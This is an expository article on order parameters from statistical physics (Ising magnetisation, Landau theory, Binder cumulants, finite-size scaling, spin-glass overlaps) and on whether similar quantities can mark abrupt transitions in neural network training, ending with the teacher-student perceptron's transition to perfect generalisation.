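# Order parameters from statistical physics as signals of abrupt change in machine-learning systems

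## How physicists recognise a phase transition

An order parameter is a single measurable quantity that takes clearly different values in two phases of a system. The standard example is the magnetisation of iron, which is substantial below a certain temperature and zero above it. The idea comes from statistical physics, which explains the behaviour of bulk matter from the behaviour of its many small parts. Neural networks also have many small parts, and they too sometimes change abruptly, either during training or when their developers alter the amount of data, the size of the network or some other setting. Researchers have therefore looked for similar quantities that show when a network has passed from one regime to another and, ideally, when it is about to. The standards for judging these quantities come from physicists' work on magnets and fluids.

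### A magnet in one equation

The Ising model is the simplest useful model of a magnet. Atomic spins sit on the sites of a lattice, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and two neighbours have a lower energy when they point the same way. A microstate is a complete list of which spins point up and which point down. A hundred spins already have more than 10³⁰ microstates, so physicists work with macroscopic quantities, which are numbers computed from the whole list. The order parameter is one such quantity, the magnetisation $m$, which is the average of all the spins. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies to bring about the transition. For other transitions, *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) lists electric polarisation as the order parameter for ferroelectric materials and density for the change from liquid to gas.

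To find out how $m$ depends on temperature, Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, follows an argument of Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss. A lone spin in a magnetic field $h$ (measured in units of temperature) has the average value $\tanh h$, which runs smoothly from −1 to +1 as the field goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. A spin inside a magnet also feels its neighbours. Their influence fluctuates, but Weiss replaced it by its average, which is proportional to $m$. This replacement is the mean-field approximation. With no outside field it gives

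$$m = \tanh\left(m\,\frac{T_c}{T}\right),$$

where $T_c$ is the critical temperature.

Since $m$ appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value, put it in on the right, and repeat with the result. At half the critical temperature, a first guess of 1 gives 0.964, then 0.959, and eventually settles at 0.9575. At twice the critical temperature, the same guess gives 0.462, 0.227, 0.113 and so on towards 0. Repeating this at other temperatures gives $m$ = 0.525 at 0.9 $T_c$, 0.1725 at 0.99 $T_c$, and exactly 0 at $T_c$ and above. More than half of the magnetisation disappears between 0.9 $T_c$ and $T_c$, without a jump.

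Below $T_c$ the solutions come in pairs, $+m$ and $-m$, because swapping up and down leaves the model unchanged. A real magnet settles into one of the two, and physicists call this symmetry breaking. The value $m = 0$ still solves the equation below $T_c$, but it is unstable.

*Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) compares the mean-field approximation with the exact solution for a square lattice. Mean-field theory puts the critical temperature at 4 times the coupling between neighbours, but the exact value is 2.269 times the coupling. It also gets the shape of the magnetisation curve wrong. Close to $T_c$ the magnetisation grows as $|t|^\beta$, where $t = (T-T_c)/T_c$ is the relative distance from the transition. Mean-field theory gives $\beta = 1/2$, while the exact value is 1/8 in two dimensions and simulations give about 0.33 in three. One per cent below the transition,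 $|t|^\beta$ is 0.1 with the mean-field exponent and 0.56 with the exact two-dimensional exponent. A continuous transition can therefore look much like a jump when measured at only a few temperatures. The approximation becomes exact when every spin interacts equally with every other and the number of spins goes to infinity.

### Landau's free energy

Lev Landau found a description in 1937 that needs no model of the atoms. *Theories of Matter* (2010) recounts how he started from the observation that a critical point goes with a broken symmetry, and used the order parameter to express how far the breaking has gone. His tool was the free energy, which is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy (a measure of how many microstates share the same $m$). A system in equilibrium settles where its free energy is lowest. Near the transition $m$ is small, so a few powers of it should be enough,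 and odd powers drop out because flipping every spin reverses $m$ and leaves the energy alone. In the form that Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, use, the free energy per unit volume is

$$f(m) = f_0 + a\,m^2 + b\,m^4, \qquad a = a_0\,\frac{T-T_c}{T_c},$$

with $a_0$ and $b$ positive.

Above $T_c$ the coefficient $a$ is positive and the curve has one valley, at $m = 0$. As the temperature falls towards $T_c$ the bottom of that valley gets flatter. Below $T_c$, $a$ is negative, the old minimum has turned into a hump, and there are two valleys, at

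$$m = \pm\sqrt{-a/2b}.$$

These minima start at zero and move outwards as the temperature drops further, so the order parameter grows continuously, in proportion to the square root of the distance below $T_c$, as in the mean-field magnet. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition. Every term in $f$ is a smooth function of temperature, so the kink in $m$ comes entirely from minimising $f$.

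Now suppose that the symmetry between $+m$ and $-m$ is absent, so that a cubic term may appear. Take, with round numbers,

$$f(m) = a\,m^2 - 4m^3 + 2m^4,$$

and let $a$ fall as the system cools. (The scale of $m$ is arbitrary here.) At $a = 3$ there is one valley, at zero. Once $a$ drops below 2.25 a second valley exists, some distance away, but it is shallower. At $a = 2$ the expression becomes $2m^2(1-m)^2$, which is zero both at $m = 0$ and at $m = 1$: two equally deep valleys with a ridge between them. Below that the outer valley is the deeper one, and the equilibrium value of $m$ has gone from 0 to 1 without passing through anything in between. This is a first-order transition. Hohenberg and Krekhov note that a negative fourth-order term, with a positive sixth-order term to keep the free energy from falling without limit, produces a jump too, and that version keeps the symmetry.

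When the two valleys are equally deep, both phases can be present at once, which is called coexistence. Because a ridge separates the valleys, a system that cools slowly with little noise stays in the valley at zero even after the other has become deeper. In the example, it stays there until $a$ reaches 0, where that valley vanishes and $m$ jumps to 1.5. On warming, it stays in the outer valley until $a = 2.25$, where $m$ has shrunk to 0.75, and then drops to zero. This difference between the transition points on cooling and warming is called hysteresis, and a state that persists after the other valley has become deeper is called metastable. The gap between the two transition points can be small. *Phenomenological approach of the thermodynamic properties of CDW (SDW) systems* (2019) applies a free energy with a cubic term to the compound Lu₅Ir₄Si₁₀, whose electrons form a standing wave below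 about 80 kelvin, and puts the hysteresis there at about 1 kelvin.

In the familiar case of water, the order parameter is density, which drops at the boiling point from that of a liquid to that of a vapour. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses vapour in a closed container to explain how two phases coexist. As the volume shrinks, the pressure rises until a dense state becomes as favourable as the thin one and droplets appear. The vapour does not all condense at once, because that would lower the pressure and make droplets unfavourable again. Instead, the liquid fraction grows gradually as the volume shrinks further. Measuring only the average density would therefore show a gradual change, even though each small region is either liquid or vapour.

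The line of boiling points for water ends at a critical point, at high temperature and pressure. Kadanoff points out that one can take water round this point, from liquid to vapour, without crossing a phase transition.

### Why no finite system has a true singularity

Strictly, a phase transition is a singularity in the free energy, a point where it stops being a smooth function of temperature or field. A magnet with finitely many spins has no such point, because its free energy comes from the logarithm of a sum over microstates. Each microstate contributes an exponential of its energy divided by temperature, and the logarithm of a finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth. Singularities appear only in the thermodynamic limit, as the number of spins goes to infinity. Kadanoff repeats a story about a 1937 meeting where physicists could not agree whether such a sum could explain a sharp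 transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

Mean-field theory gets this wrong, since it predicts a transition even in a small magnet. (It also predicts one for spins along a line, where heat breaks the chain of aligned neighbours at some point and there is no ordered phase at all.)

Real transitions look sharp because the systems have so many parts. If two valleys differ in free energy by 0.01 per spin, in units of temperature, then a system of $N$ spins is $e^{-0.01N}$ times as likely to be in the shallower valley as in the deeper one. For 100 spins this ratio is 0.37, so the system spends a good part of its time in the shallower valley. For 10,000 spins it is about 10⁻⁴⁴. In a larger system, a smaller change in temperature or field is enough to shift the system almost entirely from one valley to the other, so the measured curve is steeper.

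Size also affects how to measure $m$. A small magnet below $T_c$ occasionally flips between mostly up and mostly down, so its long-run average magnetisation is zero at every temperature. Physicists running simulations therefore average $|m|$ or $m^2$, which do not cancel. The time between flips grows with the size of the system, and a large magnet keeps its direction for longer than any observation lasts.

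### Telling a transition from a crossover

All measured curves are smooth, so a steep one may be either a transition rounded off by the system's finite size or a crossover, which stays smooth however large the system is. Adding a small constant field, say 0.01, inside the tanh turns the mean-field magnet's transition into a crossover. At 0.9, 1 and 1.1 times $T_c$, the magnetisation is then 0.558, 0.305 and 0.106, compared with 0.525, 0 and 0 without the field. The curve still falls steeply in the same region, but there is no longer a temperature at which magnetisation first appears, however many spins are added.

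One thing to look at is the susceptibility $\chi$, the change in the order parameter per unit of a very small push. In Landau's theory it equals $1/2a$ above a continuous transition, so it grows without limit as the temperature approaches $T_c$: ten times closer means ten times more responsive. In equilibrium nobody has to apply the push, because the susceptibility is proportional to the size of the spontaneous fluctuations,

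$$\chi = \frac{N}{T}\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle |m|\rangle^2\right),$$

where the angle brackets are averages over many measurements. A peak in $\chi$ does not settle the question, since a crossover has a peak too. What counts is whether the peak keeps growing with the size of the system.

Finite-size scaling makes that comparison quantitative. Near a continuous transition, spins are correlated over a distance called the correlation length, which diverges at $T_c$ in an infinite system. In a lattice of side $L$ it cannot exceed $L$, so quantities that would otherwise diverge level off at values that depend on $L$. For the square-lattice Ising magnet, the peak of the susceptibility rises as $L^{7/4}$, so each doubling of the side multiplies it by about 3.4. In a crossover the correlation length stays finite, and the peak stops rising once the lattice is much wider than that length.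 The simulations in *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* also show how size dependence distinguishes a transition, using $\langle m^2\rangle$. Above $T_c$, doubling the side reduces it to a quarter of its previous value, while at $T_c$ it falls only to about 84 per cent. Below $T_c$, it settles at a value above zero as the lattice grows.

Rescaling the axes by the right powers of $L$ makes the curves for different sizes coincide. This collapse is strong evidence of a phase transition, and the powers that produce it are themselves measurements. A fit to lattices of side 64 to 512 gave a critical temperature of 2.26921 ± 0.00002, against an exact 2.26919. Including lattices of side 32 moved the estimate about three error bars away from the exact value, even though this model's finite-size corrections are unusually small. A test on only two or three small sizes therefore deserves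 some suspicion.

The Binder cumulant needs no exponents at all. It is

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

In a large ordered magnet, $m$ is always close to one of two opposite values, so $\langle m^4\rangle$ equals $\langle m^2\rangle^2$ and $U$ is 2/3. In a large disordered magnet, $m$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, so $\langle m^4\rangle$ is three times $\langle m^2\rangle^2$ and $U$ is 0. Between these two values, the curve of $U$ against temperature is steeper for larger systems. *Frustrated quantum Ising spins simulated by spinless bosons in a tilted lattice* (2012) explains why the curves for different sizes should cross at the critical temperature $T_c$. Near $T_c$, $U$ depends on temperature and size only through one combination of them, which is zero at $T_c$ for every size. In practice the crossings drift a little. *When Does Triadic Balance Reduce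 to Pairwise Order?* (2026) uses system sizes from 64 to 2,048, extrapolates the crossings of pairs of sizes to the infinite limit, and finds them consistent with an exactly known critical temperature of 1/8. The crossings lie near $U$ = 0.48, and theory gives 0.476 for a two-component order parameter of that kind.

*The finite temperature transition for 2-flavour lattice QCD at finite isospin density*, a study of nuclear matter at high temperature, lists the values that the ratio $\langle m^4\rangle/\langle m^2\rangle^2$ approaches in an infinite system: 3 for a crossover, 1 for a first-order transition and 1.604 at a critical point of the three-dimensional Ising type. The corresponding values of $U$ are 0, 2/3 and 0.465. The averages here must use fluctuations of $m$ about its mean, because otherwise a magnet in a constant field would appear ordered.

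A crossing alone does not show which kind of transition has occurred. *Quantum Fluctuations Driven Orientational Disordering* notes that the curves also meet, for practical purposes, at a first-order transition. A dip of $U$ below zero is a better sign of a jump, and *The Ising model coupled to 2d orders* (2018) uses it to tell the two kinds apart. The dip occurs because ordered and disordered phases coexist. If a system spends 99 per cent of its time disordered, with $m$ scattering around zero by 0.05, and 1 per cent at $m = \pm 1$, the rare visits to $\pm 1$ account for nearly all of $\langle m^4\rangle$, and $U$ is about −20. A histogram of $m$ gives the same information more directly, because at a first-order transition some peaks grow as other, separate peaks shrink, while at a continuous one a single peak splits in two. Weak first-order transitions remain hard to identify, because the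 jump may appear only in systems too large to simulate.

### Critical slowing down

As Landau's valley flattens, the system also recovers more slowly from a disturbance. Hohenberg and Krekhov show that if the order parameter moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, a small displacement dies away at the rate $\Lambda/\chi$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant of the material. This rate goes to zero as $\chi$ diverges, an effect called critical slowing down. The repeated substitution used earlier to solve the mean-field equation slows down in the same way. Above $T_c$, each round multiplies a small $m$ by $T_c/T$, so halving it takes one round at twice $T_c$, about 7 rounds at 1.1 $T_c$ and about 70 at 1.01 $T_c$.

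Slowing down can give advance warning because it begins before the transition. At 1.01 $T_c$ the equilibrium magnetisation is still zero, as it is at 2 $T_c$, so the average magnetisation doesn't reveal that the transition is near. But the magnet takes longer to recover from a small disturbance than it does at 2 $T_c$, and its random fluctuations last longer. These signs indicate how close the control parameter is to its critical value. Predicting when the transition will happen also requires knowing how fast that parameter is changing.

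A first-order transition can happen with little or no slowing beforehand. In the worked example, the two valleys are equally deep at $a = 2$, but the one at zero still has steep sides there and flattens only at $a = 0$. A large enough disturbance can carry the system over the ridge before the valley flattens. Slowing also makes measurement harder. Near a continuous transition, successive measurements stay correlated for a long time, so a short run yields far fewer independent samples than measurements, just where precision matters most.

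### The machine-learning terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A network may have thousands or many billions of them, and the full list is the closest thing it has to a microstate. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. In each of many small training steps, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, usually from a small batch of examples, and then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay is an added pull on every weight towards zero.

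Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples used for training, and test accuracy is the share on examples withheld from training. The two can differ for a long time, especially in grokking, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so repeating the same training with several seeds shows how much a result depends on chance. A transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in the sequence.

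Some of this translates fairly easily into physics. Rubin and colleagues add random noise to the training of small networks and run it until the weights settle into an equilibrium distribution. The network then visits sets of weights with definite probabilities, much as a warm magnet visits its microstates. Their control parameters are the number of training examples, the strength of the noise and the width of the network. Other researchers vary the weight decay or track the number of training steps, which has no counterpart in an equilibrium magnet.

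## Why a neural network has no obvious order parameter

Physicists compare systems of several sizes to decide whether a steep curve marks a phase transition. The size of a magnet is its number of spins. For a neural network, the possible measures of size include width (units per layer), depth (number of layers), the number of weights, the number of training examples and the size of the task. Researchers do not agree on which of these should go to infinity.

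### Which size should grow

The choice of which quantities go to infinity can create a transition or remove it. Suppose a linear rule has $D$ unknown weights and a learner receives $P$ exact examples of it. Each example supplies one equation, so the examples determine the rule once $P$ reaches $D$. The learner never finds the rule if $D$ goes to infinity while $P$ stays fixed, and always finds it if $P$ goes to infinity while $D$ stays fixed. A threshold remains only if both grow in proportion, and it then lies at $P/D = 1$. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) takes a limit of this kind, enlarging both dimensions of a weight matrix at a fixed ratio. Binder cumulants for different matrix sizes then cross at a critical value of the step size, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

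Other choices of system size conflict with one another. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) uses the number of training examples. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) treats that number as the control parameter and instead takes to infinity a factor that grows with the length of the input sequence. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) hypothesizes that the parameter count is the system size, and uses a set of language models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters. Different developers trained those models on different data, so the models differ in more than size.

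Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, object to varying a network's width, depth or parameter count, because changing any of them produces a different class of model. They enlarge the arithmetic task instead and keep the network fixed, as does *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026).

### Training never settles into equilibrium

A physicist can hold a magnet at a fixed temperature until it settles, then measure it. Training time can't be held fixed in this way, because further training moves a network from step 10,000 to step 10,001. The network's weights at a given step also depend on their starting values and the size of the steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) cautions, citing a review by Bahri and colleagues, that deep learning operates far from equilibrium,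 which makes "phase transition" a metaphor for a change of regime.

Steep curves against training time are also easy to produce. Take a network with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $ab$ times its input, and train it to reproduce the input. The product $m = ab$ should then become 1. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are very small, the product follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(1-m),$$

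with time in suitable units. Starting from 0.001, $m$ passes 0.1 at time 2.4 and 0.9 at time 4.6. Starting from a millionth, it passes 0.1 at 5.8 and 0.9 at 8.0. A smaller start lengthens the plateau and leaves the rise just as quick, so the curve looks more and more like a sudden event after a long wait. But this network has only two weights, and nothing in it is going to infinity.

Researchers can get closer to the physicist's procedure by training many networks to the end, each at a different value of a quantity they control, and comparing the final states. Bi and colleagues do this by varying the share of examples used for training. They average over random seeds rather than over thermal fluctuations as a physicist would, so they describe their susceptibility as an operational measure and not a true thermodynamic response.

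Training time is less of a problem in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns a probability to every pattern of its units, as a magnet at nonzero temperature does to its microstates. One can freeze the weights at any step, treat them as couplings between spins, and let the units come to equilibrium. In *Disorder, phase transitions, and (lattice) quantum field-theoretic machine learning*, Bachtis asks whether the transitions seen during training are "genuine", meaning that they persist in the thermodynamic limit. He tests this by rescaling the training images to 14×14, 28×28 and 56×56 pixels, and the results are consistent with mean-field behaviour. Most current networks have no internal equilibrium of this kind.

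### Many sets of weights, one function

Magnetisation is an average over spins, so an average over weights seems the natural thing to try. It fails even for a network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output). Let each unit multiply the input $x$ by an incoming weight, apply tanh, and multiply the result by an outgoing weight. With incoming weights 2 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and −1, the network computes

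$$f(x) = 3\tanh(2x) - \tanh(x).$$

Swapping the two units only changes the order of the terms. Reversing both weights of one unit changes nothing either, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ and the two minus signs cancel. All of these networks therefore compute the same function:

| Change | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Average incoming weight | Sum of in × out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | 1, −1 | 1.5 | 5 |
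| Swap the units | 1, −1 | 2, 3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Reverse unit 1 | −2, −3 | 1, −1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Reverse both | −2, −3 | −1, 1 | −1.5 | 5 |

This network has eight such versions, and one with ten distinct hidden units has about 3.7 billion. Training from random starting weights is equally likely to reach any of them, so the average incoming weight over many seeds is zero however well the networks have learned. Averaging two trained networks weight by weight does not give a useful measure either. The average of the first two rows has two identical units and computes $2\tanh(1.5x)$, which is 1.27 at $x = 0.5$, while both original networks give 1.82.

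The last column suggests a solution. Multiplying each unit's two weights removes the effect of the sign, and adding the products over the units removes the effect of their order. The result is the slope of $f$ at zero. Physicists deal with a similar redundancy in nematic liquid crystals, whose long molecules line up but have no preferred end. Sethna's *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology* (1992) describes their order parameter as a headless vector, for which $n$ and $-n$ are the same state.

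A quantity that ignores sign and order may still change when the network's function does not. The sum of squared weights stays the same under both changes in the table. But many networks use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the function, but it can greatly change the sum of squares.

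### One quantity or several

Iron loses its magnetisation at about 770 °C and melts at about 1,540 °C, so magnetisation cannot reveal the melting. A language model learns many things, so a quantity that tracks one change may miss others. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's responses to different prompts changed abruptly at different times in training.

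A single overall measure can completely hide abrupt changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a simple model in which a network acquires separate skills one at a time, and its loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. Learning a skill needed for one example in a thousand lowers the loss by only 0.001, even if the network goes from always failing at that skill to always succeeding. With enough skills of different frequencies, the total loss falls smoothly even though the network acquires each skill suddenly. Searching for one order parameter for "capability" may therefore be a mistake, at least in models trained on varied text.

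### No recipe for the choice

Physicists normally start from a broken symmetry and build a quantity that measures the breaking. Even then, Sethna remarks, guessing the order parameter "isn't always so straightforward". Physicists took many years to find that the order parameter for superconductors and superfluid helium was a complex number. Arnold and colleagues quote Sethna's later textbook, which describes finding order parameters as "considered an art". Nielsen writes in *Things I don't understand* that the order parameter is "usually divined, as opposed to defined".

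For most changes in a neural network, nobody knows which symmetry breaks, if any does. Researchers choose by hand which quantities to track, and Arnold and colleagues warn that a quantity chosen this way can miss a real transition or indicate a spurious one.

### What spin glasses offer

Physicists had a related problem with spin glasses, which are typically metals with magnetic atoms scattered through them. At random, some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways. The spins keep changing direction when the material is warm and freeze when it is cold enough. The frozen pattern looks random, with as many spins up as down, so the magnetisation is zero in both phases.

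The solution was to stop asking which way the spins point and ask whether the pattern repeats. Take two copies of the system with identical couplings, let each reach equilibrium separately, and compute their overlap,

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{(1)} s_i^{(2)},$$

where $s_i^{(1)}$ and $s_i^{(2)}$ are the values of spin $i$ in the two copies. If both copies read up, down, down, up, each has zero magnetisation but the overlap is 1. If the second reads up, up, down, down, the overlap is 0. (Reversing every spin in one copy changes the sign of $q$, so its size is what counts.)

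Samuel Edwards and Philip Anderson defined their order parameter, $q$, by averaging each spin over a long time, squaring the result, and averaging over all the spins. It is zero if the spins keep flipping and positive if they freeze in any pattern. Giorgio Parisi later found that a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other has many frozen states, which resemble one another to different degrees. Two copies of the system may settle into different states, so no single value of $q$ describes the phase. Parisi's order parameter is in effect the distribution of overlaps, which measure how closely the states of two copies match.

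Training two neural networks on the same data with different seeds and comparing them is an appealing way to measure order, because one doesn't need to know in advance what the ordered state looks like. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts how John Hopfield borrowed the physics of spin glasses in 1982 to build networks that store and recall memories. Each unit in a Hopfield network stands for a fixed element of the stored pattern, such as one pixel, so the units cannot be swapped. The number of units is also a natural measure of the network's size. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) studies an extended network of this type, in which the magnetisation (here the agreement with a stored pattern) drops as the network has to store more, and drops more steeply as the number of units grows.

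Spin 5 in one copy of a spin glass corresponds to spin 5 in the other because both have the same couplings to their neighbours, but hidden unit 5 in one trained network may do the job of unit 12 in another. The incoming weights in the first row of the table have normalised overlaps of 0.8, −0.6 and −1 with those in the other three rows, though all four networks compute the same function. Researchers therefore have to match up the units before comparing weights, or compare the networks' outputs instead.

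Two networks can also agree without being right, as when both memorise the same wrong labels. Spin glasses relax extremely slowly, so physicists have to check that a large overlap between two copies doesn't just mean that they started alike and haven't had time to separate. This check is harder for networks that never reach equilibrium.

### Strict and loose uses of "phase transition"

Strictly, only an infinite system has phase transitions, and both *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) and *Phase Transitions in Attention* use the term in that sense. Zhao warns that a phase transition is "not merely a steep curve" and that experiments on grokking usually have no thermodynamic limit built into them. Zhao's book therefore uses the term operationally. It defines an order parameter as a single number computed from the network that is near 0 when the network memorises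 and near 1 when it has learned a structured rule. Zhao also asks for evidence that the number tracks a mechanism, and for a test of whether the change gets sharper or more stable under controlled changes in data, width, regularisation (such as weight decay) or computing power.

Arnold and colleagues define a transition more loosely, as a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour when a control parameter varies. They note that this also covers the transitions of physics. The looser definition is practical because a developer usually has one model at one size, and retraining it at six sizes may cost too much. Users will also care about a steep change in the model's behaviour whether or not the change would become singular in an infinite network.

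Whether a change looks sudden depends on the scale of the plot. A change that takes 1,000 steps looks abrupt in a run of a million steps and gradual in a run of 5,000. Hong and Hong trained a small language model, with 3.6 million parameters, on Shakespeare's text. They found a shift in its word statistics that the loss curve did not show, and proposed the coherence of its words as an order parameter. Because they used only one model size, they can claim a transition in the loose sense but cannot test for one in the strict sense. Bi and colleagues criticise the common practice of claiming a transition after fitting an S-shaped curve to a single run.

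The strict definition is worth the extra effort for predicting how a larger network will behave, because a transition, unlike a crossover, should sharpen as the network grows. It is also worth the effort for applying other results from physics, such as critical slowing down before a continuous transition. The loose definition is enough for detecting a change after it has happened.

### Five tests

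A quantity can be useful without meeting the strict definition, so it helps to ask five questions about it separately.

1. Does the quantity separate the regimes? Its values in the two regimes should differ by much more than they scatter within each. A number that creeps upwards throughout training is higher at the end than at the start, but it marks no boundary.

2. Is it something other than the score to be explained? Test accuracy cannot explain a jump in test accuracy, and a pass-or-fail score can turn smooth improvement into a jump. Zhao finds an order parameter more convincing if it changes before the test score does. Bi and colleagues rule out both loss and accuracy, on the ground that neither measures how the network represents its inputs internally.

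3. Does its change sharpen with size? Answering this takes several sizes and a reason for choosing that measure of size. It also takes a result that would count as failure. Bi and colleagues name some: curves that do not steepen, crossings that drift steadily, or a susceptibility peak that levels off.

4. Does it recur across seeds and setups? A single run can jump by accident. A quantity that works for many seeds on one task may still depend on that task, or on one design of network.

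5. Was it fixed before the result was known? Suppose each candidate quantity has a 5 per cent chance of showing a convincing jump at the right moment by luck. A researcher who tries twenty independent candidates then has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a large network offers thousands. Testing the chosen quantity on fresh runs, with its definition unchanged, guards against this.

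## Overlap with a teacher in the perceptron

Choosing an order parameter is much easier when the weights a network should find are already known. Theorists arrange this by using two networks. The teacher has fixed weights and labels a set of random inputs. The student, which usually has the same design, is trained only on those inputs and labels, and must find weights that reproduce the labels. Theorists measure the student's progress by comparing its weights with the teacher's, and for the simplest network, the perceptron, they can calculate the result in advance.

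That network is the perceptron, which has no hidden units. It multiplies each of its $N$ inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) scales both lists of weights to have length $\sqrt N$, and the teacher-student overlap is then

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^{\text{student}}\, w_i^{\text{teacher}}.$$

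The overlap is 1 if the student has found the teacher's weights and about 0 if their weights are unrelated. It has the same formula as the spin-glass overlap, with the teacher as the second copy. Because the perceptron has no hidden units, there are none to match between student and teacher before computing the overlap.

The control parameter is the load $\alpha$, the number of examples per weight. The generalisation error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that student and teacher disagree about a fresh random input. As *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains, it depends only on the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as arrows. Each perceptron divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to its arrow. If the angle between the arrows is $\theta$, the inputs on which the two disagree fill two wedges of angle $\theta$ out of a full circle. The cosine of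 $\theta$ is $R$, so

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

An overlap of 0 gives an error of 0.5, which is guessing. An overlap of 0.9 gives 0.144, and even 0.99 still gives 0.045.

### Counting the students that survive

Suppose that every weight is either +1 or −1. There are then $2^N$ possible students, one of which is the teacher, and each example eliminates those that get it wrong. A student with $R = 0.7$ agrees with the teacher on 85 per cent of the weights. The number of students at overlap $R$ grows as $e^{Ns(R)}$, where the entropy per weight is

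$$s(R) = -\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2} - \frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

Any one of them gets a random example right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and all $\alpha N$ examples right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha N}$. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of survivors at overlap $R$:

$$\exp\left\{N\left[s(R) + \alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)\right]\right\}.$$

For large $N$, only the sign of the square bracket matters. At $R = 0.7$, the entropy is 0.423 and each unit of $\alpha$ subtracts 0.292, so the bracket turns negative at $\alpha = 0.423/0.292 \approx 1.45$.

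| Overlap $R$ | Error | Entropy per weight | Cost per unit of $\alpha$ | Load at which they balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.562 | 0.405 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.253 | 0.423 | 0.292 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.199 | 0.155 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.68 |

The last column peaks at about 1.45, very close to $R = 0.7$, so above that load we expect no imperfect student to agree with the teacher on every example. Physicists call this the annealed estimate.

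The table also shows why $R$ has to jump. Students with $R = 0.99$ disappear at a load of 0.68, long before those with $R = 0.7$, so the survivors' overlap cannot rise gradually to 1. Few students are close to the teacher, and the examples are surprisingly effective at ruling them out. With 10,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight errs on 0.64 per cent of inputs. At a load of 1.45, it would get about 92 of the 14,500 examples wrong on average, so its chance of getting them all right is around 10⁻⁴⁰.

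The expected number of wrong students can be much larger than the typical number, though. If 99 sets of examples out of 100 leave no wrong student and the hundredth leaves a million, the average is 10,000 and the typical number is zero. The annealed estimate is therefore only an upper limit on the true threshold, but it is a rigorous one. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proved that almost certainly no wrong student remains at a load of 2.0821, and Lyuu and Rivin lowered that figure to 1.44797 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) mentions a simple lower limit. Each label supplies at most one bit of information and the teacher's weights contain $N$ bits, so the weights cannot be determined with certainty at a load below 1.

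Physicists locate the transition between 1 and 1.448 by averaging the logarithm of the number of survivors, an average that a few unusual sets of examples cannot dominate. The replica method calculates it by taking several copies of the student, all given the same examples, and extending the resulting formula to zero copies. Györgyi was among the physicists who found the transition this way around 1990. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the threshold as about 1.245 examples per weight. Below it, exponentially many students fit all the examples, and above it only the teacher does. *Optimal Errors* puts the threshold at 1.249. A student with 1,000 weights thus needs roughly 1,250 examples, at which point $R$ jumps to 1.

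### The poor state outlasts the transition

A student can also train with noise, at a temperature $T$, so that it sometimes accepts a change that makes its answers worse. For very noisy training, *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* gives the free energy per weight as

$$f(R) = \alpha\,\varepsilon(R) - T\,s(R),$$

where the student's errors supply the energy. Everything depends on the ratio $\alpha/T$.

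This curve has a valley at $R = 1$ for any positive load, and at small loads it has a deeper one at a lower overlap. The two are equally deep at $\alpha/T = 1.70$, where the lower-overlap valley is at $R = 0.58$ and the student gets 30 per cent of fresh inputs wrong. Beyond that load the teacher is the equilibrium state, but the other valley persists until $\alpha/T = 2.08$, when it is at $R = 0.83$ and the error there is still 19 per cent. A student that changes one weight at a time can stay in that valley long after there are enough examples to identify the teacher.

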